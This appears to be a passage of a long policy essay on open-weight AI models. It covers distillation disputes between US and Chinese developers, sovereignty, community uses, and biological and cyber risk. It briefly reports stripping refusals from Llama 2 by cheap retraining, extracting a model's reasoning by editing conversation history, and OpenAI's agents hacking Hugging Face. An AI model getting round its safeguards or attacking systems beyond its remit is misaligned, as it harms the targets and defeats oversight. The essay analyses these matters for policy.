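| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The table doesn't show that the lag is growing, because most rows measure different abilities. Only the first two cover general capability, and they differ by a month. Epoch AI compares the gap since January 2026 to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. FutureSearch reports that a US government evaluation put one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind. It also finds that no open model has ever held first place outright on a broad index.

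These estimates have errors in both directions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more useful than open models with similar scores, so the real lag may be longer. But evaluators often test more closed models than open ones. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck, which makes the lag look too long.

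Nearly all of the largest and best open models of 2026 were Chinese. RedMonk names only two exceptions, one from Thinking Machines and one from NVIDIA. When CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed the debate during the Biden administration, most open development took place in the United States and allied countries, and CSET counted that as a benefit for the United States. The Chinese lead reversed that argument, so the same policy of free release can look good or bad for a state's security depending on who is ahead in open models.

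American companies have adopted the Chinese models quickly. RedMonk cites a report that the Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. The best evidence about individual companies comes from an investigation by two US House committees. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures would miss this use.

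### What distillation can and cannot do

One explanation for the short lag is that Chinese developers learn from American models. To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This helps most with hard problems. If the developer's own model solves one hard problem in ten and the stronger model solves eight in ten, the developer can collect the same number of correct solutions from the stronger model with an eighth of the attempts.

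Companies routinely distill their own models, as Google did to make Gemma from Gemini and Anthropic did to make Haiku from Opus. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models needs targeted legal remedies. Amodei agrees, and adds that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. That limit is plausible, since a distilled model is trained on the leading model's answers, which show only what that model can already do.

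The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models is stronger than it was in the summer, when RedMonk described the accusations as unsubstantiated. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on this. But it is harder to show how much the copying helped than to show that it happened, and Artzi notes that some researchers doubt the accusations because of the timing and the limits of distillation.

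Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude and introduced new defenses. One defense stops users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that can help extract the model's reasoning. If such defenses work, open models should fall further behind.

### Whether publishing keeps more states independent

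A state without a leading developer can use published weights to get closer to the frontier. Suppose its own models would be two years behind the frontier, and it needs a month to prepare a defense against a cyberattack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, it can withstand only an attack that takes more than 25 months to prepare. If it downloads a model that is four months behind, it can withstand any attack that takes more than five months to prepare. This assumes that the published model is good enough for the defense and that the state has the chips to run it.

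Publishing weights does much less for persistence if strength depends on computing power. Suppose American companies own 55 percent of the world's AI chips and their models get twice as much out of each chip as everyone else's, which gives them about 71 percent of the total strength. If open weights give everyone equally good models, the American share of strength falls to 55 percent, the same as the American share of chips. That is still more than half, so in the static coalition model every other state would still be inessential.

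A leader can also use what its followers publish. Suppose a leader finds ten improvements a year, each of five followers finds four, and every improvement raises capability by 10 percent. If nobody shares, the leader gains six more improvements than each follower, and its lead grows by a factor of 1.77. If the followers publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, each follower has twenty improvements and the leader has thirty. The followers advance faster than they would alone, but the leader's lead over each of them grows by a factor of 2.59. If distillation lets them recover six of the leader's ten improvements, the factor drops to 1.46.

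In practice the leader would learn less than this, because weights alone don't reveal the training data and methods. But the example shows a weakness in Just Security's argument that export controls can no longer determine who leads once open releases spread innovation worldwide. The actor with the most chips and the best-kept secrets may gain the most from that spread.

Amodei's "irrelevant" is therefore right about the state that makes a model, which can use the model whether or not it publishes it, but less clearly right about other states. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned some years ago that countries under chip controls could use American open models to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. China has little to gain from American models while its own open models are the best available. But the House committees want American developers to build open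 models that can compete with China's, and if the developers succeed, the Chinese army could download those models.

Open weights mainly give smaller countries another supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes control over AI within a country's own borders as a once niche concern that many governments now share. Suppose an American and a Chinese supplier each have a 10 percent chance of cutting a country off in any year. A country that relies on one of them has a 65 percent chance of being cut off at least once in ten years. If the two decisions are independent, a country that can use either has about a 10 percent chance, over the same ten years, of losing both in the same year. Both governments might restrict exports at once in a crisis, so the real benefit is smaller.

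The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. That is true of future models, since no European government can make a Chinese company publish the next one, but less true of a model already running on European machines.

### Reassurance, suspicion and restraint

Publishing weights could make preventive war less likely. In the four-actor example, a fast-growing leader had to give something up to keep the others from attacking, and it was hard to say what an AI leader could give up. One option is to publish its weights, which would reduce its advantage. Because the leader can't take them back, its rivals don't have to trust it to keep a promise. But this shares only the current generation of models. If the leader's next model is much better and stays secret, the others will be as worried as before.

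Open models also make a rival's strength easier to judge. A government can run a rival's published model through its own tests to learn what it can do, which reduces the miscalculation that worried Waltz. But the rival may also have stronger models it hasn't published, so a government that tests K3 carefully may become too confident that it knows what the Chinese army has in secret.

Open weights make limits on training harder to verify. Suppose states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company publishes one that took 9 × 10^25. Another state can download it and continue its training with 2 × 10^25 more. The resulting model exceeds the limit, but the state's own run used only a fifth of the permitted operations. Inspectors would have to count the operations used to train the original model as well as those each state adds, which would be difficult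 because modified versions are hard to trace.

Four days after the letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed another one, called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, whose company had signed Microsoft's letter. Supporting both letters is consistent as long as open developers join any slowdown. If only the closed developers paused, open models that kept improving at their recent pace would catch up in about four months. They might take longer if they depend on distilling newer closed models, since there would be none to distill.

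### Whose values come with the weights

A state could also use open models to spread its values. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. The House committees fear that a company that adopts such a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the model's developers, and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

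This seems to conflict with the committees' claim about distillation, because a Chinese model that learned most of its habits from Claude's answers should share many of Claude's leanings. Both claims can still be true, since a developer could distill skills from an American model and then train its own to avoid certain political subjects. That would be a narrower influence than spreading a whole outlook, and researchers could measure it by comparing the distilled model's answers with its source's on political and everyday questions.

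Open weights also let recipients resist the supplier's influence. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built national models based wholly or partly on those of the French company Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. A government can train such a model on its own laws and literature, which it could do with a closed foreign model only as far as the provider allowed.

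The national versions may be less varied than their number suggests. Consensus Drift counts six such projects built on Mistral's models. Suppose a region has ten equally popular national models, six sharing one base and four with their own. The effective number of bases is 2.5, by the formula used earlier for powers. How much variety this leaves depends on how thoroughly each country has retrained its copy. For Noor, lock-in at home is also a danger, since a government that wants every school to teach one doctrine can adapt an open model to it without asking a foreign company.

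### Firms that run models and firms that train them

Open weights help a firm that uses AI but doesn't develop it. The firm can switch hosts, run the model itself, or threaten to do so when a provider raises its prices. Replacing the model is harder. DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that is part of a larger system, though it could keep running the old version during that time if the developer stopped publishing new ones. DoorDash is more exposed to its own government, which could order it to stop using the model immediately.

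Firms that train models, by contrast, can lose research funding when open rivals force prices down. RedMonk puts K3's cost at about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $4 to run, and spends the other $6 on its next model. If an open rival forces the price down to $5, the developer has $1 left per task and must sell six times as many tasks to fund the same research.

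Open developers need money too. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Firms with another source of income can afford this best. NVIDIA's open models help it sell chips, Alibaba's bring customers to its cloud, and Meta has income from advertising. Such a firm can also release a free model to weaken a rival that depends on selling models. China supports its developers with public money, including a national AI investment fund of about $8 billion.

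Openness could therefore increase the number of firms that run their own AI and reduce the number that can train it. The letter's signatories, most of whom build on models or supply those who do, would mainly notice the increase. If price competition drove out every developer without the backing of a cloud business, a chip business or a government, persistence among the firms that produce AI would decline. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a few closed providers capture their regulators and use the rules to keep newcomers out. Both outcomes are possible, and both would leave few developers at the frontier.

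"Peace" makes little sense as a goal for firms. They have no armies, and their fights over customers or staff are ordinary competition. Even a break-in between AI companies looks more like a tort than an act of war. Artzi writes that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face offered to settle if OpenAI gave $100 million to its platform. Conflicts between firms threaten peace only when governments get involved, as the US government did when it considered sanctions over distillation.

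Plurality matters less among firms than among peoples, since few would mourn the loss of a company's culture as they would the loss of a language. It still matters because firms build different rules into their products. One company may refuse to help with any hacking, while another may decide that defenders need that help. Open weights let many more firms make such choices, although firms that adapt the same base model may share mistakes none of them has noticed.

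### What Washington and Beijing have done since July

The July proposals have not become a general ban. Officials considered security warnings, limits on government purchases and the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American firms need a license to supply, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou reports that by mid-October Washington had listed no Chinese developer over distillation. Listing one might have little effect. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is already on the list, yet Brookings notes that the GLM model Hugging Face turned to in July was a version compressed by NVIDIA, an American company.

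On August 4 the White House showed companies a plan for the government to test advanced models before release. The plan exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua adds, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), that the tests are voluntary and cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open models might face review later if they make a leap in capability. The plan is close to what the letter's signatories wanted and far from Amodei's proposal of mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. It exempts models that, unlike closed ones, a developer can't withdraw after release.

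Support for American open models has so far been mostly verbal. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left them off its August list of 15 critical technologies. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). House committees went further on November 20 and called for a national effort to build American open models. They compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace.

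China's leaders have so far allowed open releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for security and control. Webster infers that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 and did not consider the risks unacceptable. Publishing weights brings Chinese companies attention and perhaps cloud customers. It also suits developers that don't have enough chips to serve all their users while training the next model.

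On October 16 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). They would also apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or ranked in the world's top ten for capability (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Public comment ran until November 15, but registration for certain transfers began immediately. Within a week, a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and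 could release models openly and license them abroad.

Washington's plan reviews closed models but not open ones. Beijing's draft does nearly the opposite, restricting the export of weights but not paid access over the internet. This makes sense for a state that wants foreign customers to keep depending on it. A Chinese company can end a foreigner's paid access on its government's orders, as Anthropic did in June on Washington's orders, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply even though it isn't doing so now.

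### Findings that would change each side's verdict

Anthropic's new defenses will test how much distillation matters. If they work and other American developers adopt similar ones, open models should fall well behind within a year or so. If the lag stays near four months, Chinese developers probably need answers from American models less than Amodei and the House committees believe, and a crackdown on distillation would do little for American security.

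A longer lag would be harder to interpret because a shortage of money could also cause it. According to Interconnects, Chinese open developers are likely to run short of money soon, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Comparing rich and poor developers could help separate the causes, since a shortage of money should slow startups much more than Alibaba, while losing access to answers from American models should slow them all.

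Amodei's case for chip controls would weaken if a Chinese developer took the overall lead using domestic chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin says Chinese companies have learned to manage the chip shortage, though doing so uses up engineering time as well as computing power. Amodei claims only that they can't get ahead without American chips, and they still trail, so this doesn't refute him. He would need to revise his claim that openness is irrelevant to state power if armies came to rely on weights published by foreign companies. Some evidence of this reliance would be secret, but some would appear in military research papers and procurement notices.

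The signatories should watch who can still afford to train leading models. If the number of independent developers kept falling while more companies had their own copies, published weights would be giving customers more freedom but concentrating frontier development. The signatories should also track whether safeguards on open models hold up and whether defenders gain more than attackers. Washington's review exempts open models, so the government will learn less about both questions before release than it could.

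An early test for smaller states will be how Beijing handles the first unreleased Chinese model above its proposed thresholds. If Beijing quickly licenses an open release, these states will have good reason to treat Chinese models as a second source of supply. If it allows only paid access, they will have K3 and whatever else they have already downloaded, and will need someone else to build the next open model.

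## Open weights when the power centers are communities or individuals

A small state that loses one supplier of AI can look for another or start building its own models. A monastery, a union branch or the few thousand speakers of a minority language can rarely do either. For them, an open-weight model may be the only capable AI that nobody else can alter or take away.

### What a community gains from its own copy

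Suppose a religious school has spent a year fitting its lessons to a closed AI tutor that explains the school's doctrines as a believer would. Then the provider ships an update, and the tutor starts adding a warning to every answer about marriage. The school can complain or leave, but it can't keep the old tutor. A government could force the same change by ordering the provider to make it. If the school ran its own copy of an open-weights model, it could keep the version it chose and change it only when its own teachers wanted to. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who must accept a company's terms to corporate serfs.

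A government can still seize the school's machines, but it is hard to seize every copy of a small model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Simon Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open models run on a personal device. If ten thousand families each keep a copy on a phone and inspectors find 99 percent of them, a hundred copies remain, and people can use any one of those to replace the copies that were seized.

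Communities have adapted published tools for years, but they can have good reasons to keep their own work closed. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labeled speech in ten days. Its engineers used free tools, first from Mozilla and later from NVIDIA, to train speech recognition on the recordings, and reached 92 percent accuracy. Te Hiku kept the recordings under a license meant to benefit Māori because it feared that foreign companies would sell the language back to its speakers.

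Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, showed in 2022 that a few thousand well-translated sentences could make large published models much better at translating African news. Dicta, an Israeli nonprofit, adapted a Mistral model to Hebrew. Its researchers had earlier trained a model for the Hebrew of rabbinic texts, which software for modern Hebrew handles badly. Neuroscientists made BrainGPT by retraining another Mistral model on papers from their field. General models had already beaten human experts at telling real experimental results from altered ones, and BrainGPT did better on that test than the original Mistral model.

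It is harder to say how much open development comes from small groups. Kaffee and Longpre's *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025) describes download records from Hugging Face. American companies once accounted for well over half of all downloads, but then unaffiliated developers, hobbyists and artists took over much of the development. Small groups now often decide which models ordinary developers can use, because they compress and repackage the large ones.

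Download counts don't show who originally trained a model. If 60 of every 100 downloads are compressed copies that hobbyists made of three companies' models, small groups account for most downloads but did none of the original training. These groups also know less than they used to about the models they adapt. In 2022 most downloaded models came with some meaningful information about their training data, but by 2025 fewer than 40 percent did.

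### Cooperation without a ruler

Many small holders of AI would need a way to make and keep agreements. Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* collects proposals for doing this without a central authority. The essay aims only to show that such futures deserve more study, and it lists their dangers, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons and constant attempts at takeover. But it argues that people underrate the dangers of central control. In its view, competition for the single most powerful job favors ruthless people, and one organization has fewer people than the whole world does who could notice its AI deceiving them.

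One proposal replaces a single general AI with many narrow services, each doing one kind of task. Another extends contracts, property rights, reputations and computer security to dealings between people and AIs. The most detailed proposal gives each person an AI that negotiates for them. Suppose two fishing villages would each catch 20 percent less if sure the other would too. Their AIs could work out a formula in an hour, but each village would still have to trust the other to follow it. Duettmann cites work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If each village has an AI that issues its fishing permits, and can check in advance that the other's AI will issue fewer as long as its own does too, the villages don't need anyone to enforce the agreement.

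This idea requires openness, since nobody can inspect a secret program. It is also far from practical, because nobody can yet prove from trillions of weights what a model will do, although one can prove theorems about short programs. Each village would also need to know that the program it inspected is the one running.

Voluntary deals also do nothing to stop a person who wants to kill as many people as possible. Duettmann's answer is security. One model is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps programs apart, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the others.

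### Defense that needs no protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his case for decentralization on defense. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he argues that free societies do best where defense is easy, citing Switzerland and the Southeast Asian highlands, whose peoples stayed out of reach of the lowland states. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He therefore thinks that spreading power without improving defense fails, because someone can step in as protector and then stay in power. He also considers it dangerous to centralize power for safety, because the central power may itself cause the disaster.

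Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, people carry pocket testers, and the outbreak ends after 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when a test detects the virus. For example, suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. Filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people take precautions that prevent 60 percent of the infections they would cause, the number falls to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks.

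Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), applies this outlook to the race between AI companies. Alexander had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, make one system safe, and release it right before their rivals catch up. Buterin asks people to judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone adopted it. By that test, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), each company might come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all of them meant well. He sympathizes with developers who publish weights because this reduces the closed companies' lead and spreads defensive tools, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He holds all these views with only medium confidence.

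Buterin's principle favors tools that work better for protection than for destruction, such as air filters. A general AI model may not be such a tool, because its skill at finding software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. The principle therefore supports giving everyone filters and secure software more clearly than it supports publishing every model.

### Nobody can recall a published model

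If the model turns out to help people make weapons, nobody can recall the hundred copies that the inspectors couldn't find. The developer also can't rely on the refusals it built in, because they are cheap to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to retrain Meta's Llama 2 until it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

People already misuse open models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum for child abuse, and judged almost 3,000 of them criminal. It warned that offenders could make such images offline, where nobody could detect them. But the case against openness rests mainly on the fear that more people will become able to kill millions.

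If n people hold a dangerous model, and each independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one event in a year is about 0.1 percent with a thousand holders and about 63 percent with a million. The table shows how this chance changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | 1,000 holders | 1,000,000 holders |
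|---|---|---|
| One in a million each, independent | 0.1% | 63% |
| Defenses stop 99% of catastrophes | 0.001% | 1% |
| AI makes each of ten steps easier | 1.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Only a 10% chance that any method works | 0.1% | 10% |

The third row shows a hypothetical attack that takes ten steps. If the attacker has a 63 percent chance of completing each step, the whole attack succeeds about 1 percent of the time. If AI raises that chance to 80 percent per step, the attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Modest help at every step can therefore make a difficult attack much more likely to succeed, but a safeguard that makes even one step nearly impossible can undo most of that increase.

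The last row keeps the average risk per holder at one in a million but makes the holders' risks correlated. Either no method works, or one does and each holder's risk is ten in a million. With a million holders, we would almost certainly learn within a year which is true. A first year without incident would therefore be far more reassuring than if the risks were independent, at least until a more capable model comes out.

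The result depends mainly on the figure of one in a million, which is probably too high for today's biology. It could mean that one holder in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But if one person in 10,000 tried, there would be 800,000 attempts a year among the world's eight billion people. If there are really about eight, only one person in a billion tries each year. At the same success rate, a million typical holders would then have a 0.001 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

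Holders of open weights may not be typical of the population, though, since people who want to do harm have a special reason to download a dangerous model. People who would never spend years on a difficult attack might also try an easy one. Closed models carry some of the same risk. If a service has 100 million customers and its filters fail for one in a thousand, 100,000 people effectively have an unfiltered model until the provider notices.

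The number of holders can also grow after release. Running Kimi K3 takes a dozen data-center chips, which keeps it out of most homes. If the memory needed to run an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, three consumer graphics cards would be enough after three years.

### Whether biology favors attackers

Amodei fears that attackers could make biological weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years. Anthropic's July statement gives Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program, as the best case for a defense. Scientists designed one of those vaccines within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but tests and manufacturing took most of a year. Better AI would not remove all of that delay. Buterin's air filters would work from the first day, but people would have to install them in millions of buildings beforehand, and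 publishing a model would not get that done.

Knowledge tests suggest that AI could already help. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialties.

A trial of practical skill in the summer of 2025 was more reassuring. For eight weeks, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory on tasks like those needed to build a virus from genetic parts. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The best open models are now stronger than those used in the trial, so its results are weak evidence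 about the present danger.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested the danger more directly by training one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is a good way to test open models because it measures what a hostile user could make of them. But each release that adds a little danger also raises the baseline for the next comparison, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

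The record of biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups is mixed. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the median non-state bioterrorism incident on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed nobody with its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, though its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Alexander concludes that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He expects that somebody will kill two people instead of one, and that the government will then panic and ban open models.

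Alexander concedes that attacks might be too rare to give that warning. Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If each takes three months and someone attempts an attack every two years on average, there is about a one in three chance that nobody tries in those 27 months. A ban also can't recall the models people already have. Alexander's partial answer is that holders of an open model still can't produce the next one. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), by danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, makes the same point. That limits how far an old model can advance, but a cheap add-on can still make it more dangerous in one subject.

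### Whether hacking favors defenders

Microsoft's letter argues that defenders need models about as good as the attackers' to simulate attacks and respond to them. It adds that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that defending critical infrastructure in particular requires broad access. The best example so far is Hugging Face, which used an open model to defend itself after closed ones refused to help.

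The strongest evidence on the other side concerns the same family of models. GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, in late September Anthropic called the model a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models, but the Firefox attacks also support it.

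Both sides can be right about different targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts software such as the Chrome browser, which updates often, with power and water systems, which can go years without a fix because they have to keep running. A browser that updates within a week is exposed for one week after its developer publishes a fix, while a water plant that updates every two years is exposed for about a hundred weeks. A better model for finding flaws doesn't help the water plant much, since it often can't install the fixes. Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to replace systems they can't repair.

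Hendrycks and colleagues draw a general rule from this. People should spread a technology widely if it favors defense, and limit it if it favors attack and one attack could cause catastrophic harm. If it favors attack but the harm stays local, they consider the question debatable. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to open weights, because the same model can be used for language tutoring, security engineering and virology.

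### How danger from individuals could concentrate power

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Few people would want to destroy a city, but a large enough population contains some who would. Bostrom suggests that continued technological progress will eventually produce something comparably dangerous and easy to make. It would then almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments worldwide cooperated to reliably stop even very rare crimes. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population.

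To stop every such crime, a government would have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear at all times. AI would interpret the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. False alarms might be manageable too. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million each day would produce about 8,000 false alarms, which a police force could investigate.

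Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system and warns that it could entrench a tyranny. But if he is right about the danger, giving individuals open models could end up concentrating power in states. Suppose developers publish ever stronger models until someone uses one to kill a hundred thousand people. Frightened voters might then accept searches of private computers and constant monitoring. Communities would lose much more than their models, because a ruler who sees every conversation can find dissenters. Open models would make the monitoring easier, since a government could use them to analyze its camera feeds without any company's permission. Alexander predicts a mild version of this sequence, in which the first AI-assisted attack leads to a panicked ban.

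Buterin replies that the watchers can cause disasters too. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A world that relied on one center would have nobody to correct such mistakes. This is a strong objection to the freedom tag, but it doesn't show that decentralized defenses would be good enough to protect a world without surveillance.

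Another reply is that a government can watch a few bottlenecks instead of everyone. Someone who wants to make a virus may need to order synthetic DNA, and sellers can screen those orders. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that AI controls can still work after developers publish weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Watching bottlenecks protects privacy far better than a freedom tag, but it fails if Amodei is right that attackers could manage with widely available materials.

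Keeping weights secret may also just postpone Bostrom's problem. Spies can steal a closed model, and as training gets cheaper, more people can build one like it. In that case, secrecy is valuable only if people use the delay to build defenses.

### Between publishing and keeping secret

Several arrangements would give communities some of the independence of open weights while leaving someone able to respond to danger.

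| Arrangement | Who can cut a community off | Can anyone withdraw a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | Only someone who seizes the machines | No |
| Release after a delay | The developer, until release | Only before release |
| Monitored access | The provider or its government | Yes |
| Weights split among countries | Enough of the countries together | Yes |
| Shared public computers | The institution that runs them | Yes, if it keeps the weights |
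| Open release without dangerous knowledge | Only someone who seizes the machines | No |

OpenAI set a precedent for delayed release in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, each with a larger model. A delay is most useful against hacking. If defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, a quarter are left after six months and a sixteenth after a year. A six-month delay helps little against a virus that takes years to defend against. A delay also works only if no rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

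Monitored access lets a provider notice and stop a user who asks about growing a dangerous virus. The school with the religious tutor would still depend on that provider. A contract could promise the school the same model for ten years, but the provider's government could override the contract.

Buterin's "transparent sandbox" would physically split a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organization held them all. The number of jurisdictions needed to run the model affects both how easily it can be shut down and who can control it. Suppose five countries hold the parts, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing to take part in a given year. If all five are needed, the chance that at least one shuts the model down is 23 percent. If any three are enough, the chance of a shutdown falls to about 0.1 percent, but three governments can then run the model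 without the other two. Countries in the minority would have to decide whether they fear a shutdown by one country more than use of the model without their consent.

He has also proposed a way to pause AI everywhere at once. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. He would exempt consumer hardware, to avoid putting a kill switch in every laptop. A village that runs K3 on data-center chips would therefore lose it in a pause, while one that runs it more slowly on consumer graphics cards would keep it.

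Public supercomputers can give communities a model they could never afford to train. More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM, a model for 46 languages, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Swiss universities trained Apertus on a national supercomputer and published its weights, training data and code in 2025. These projects have been much smaller than the leading commercial ones. BLOOM, for example, has about a sixteenth as many parameters as K3. An elected board that included the communities could decide how such a model changes and who may use it. But a minority that fears its own government should also want its own copy of the weights, because that government probably owns the building that houses the computers.

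The most promising arrangement for biology may be to publish models that never learned the dangerous parts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting model resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than ordinary safeguards withstand. It could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, so a person with the right research papers could get around the filter. Amodei sees promise in a related approach, modular training. These methods suit communities well, since a model built for Māori transcription or religious tutoring doesn't need to know how to make a virus more contagious.

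### The verdict under each reading

If Ines counts communities as power centers, open weights create more independent ones than any other arrangement. They make those communities much more independent of companies than of governments, and no policy on models can fully change that. Ines should still oppose publishing a model that greatly helps people make pandemic weapons, because one attack could lead to surveillance that ends every community's independence at once.

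Tom's measure is a poor guide here. A small group that releases a virus isn't fighting another power center, so by his measure the world could still be at peace after a million deaths. His concern applies mainly when a government blames the wrong attacker. AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, and a state that mistook one for a rival's work might retaliate. For Tom, open weights are therefore acceptable where defenses are good, and the risk grows with the number of people who could black out a city anonymously.

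Noor has the strongest reason to want open weights, because they let people keep a language or a faith in the form they choose. Noor also has the easiest compromise, because those people would lose almost nothing if developers removed virology from a model. Hacking skills are harder to give up, because a community that runs its own server needs some of them to find the server's flaws before an attacker does. For models with those skills, Noor could accept a delay during which communities and utilities get monitored access, as long as the developer commits in advance to a date for releasing the weights.
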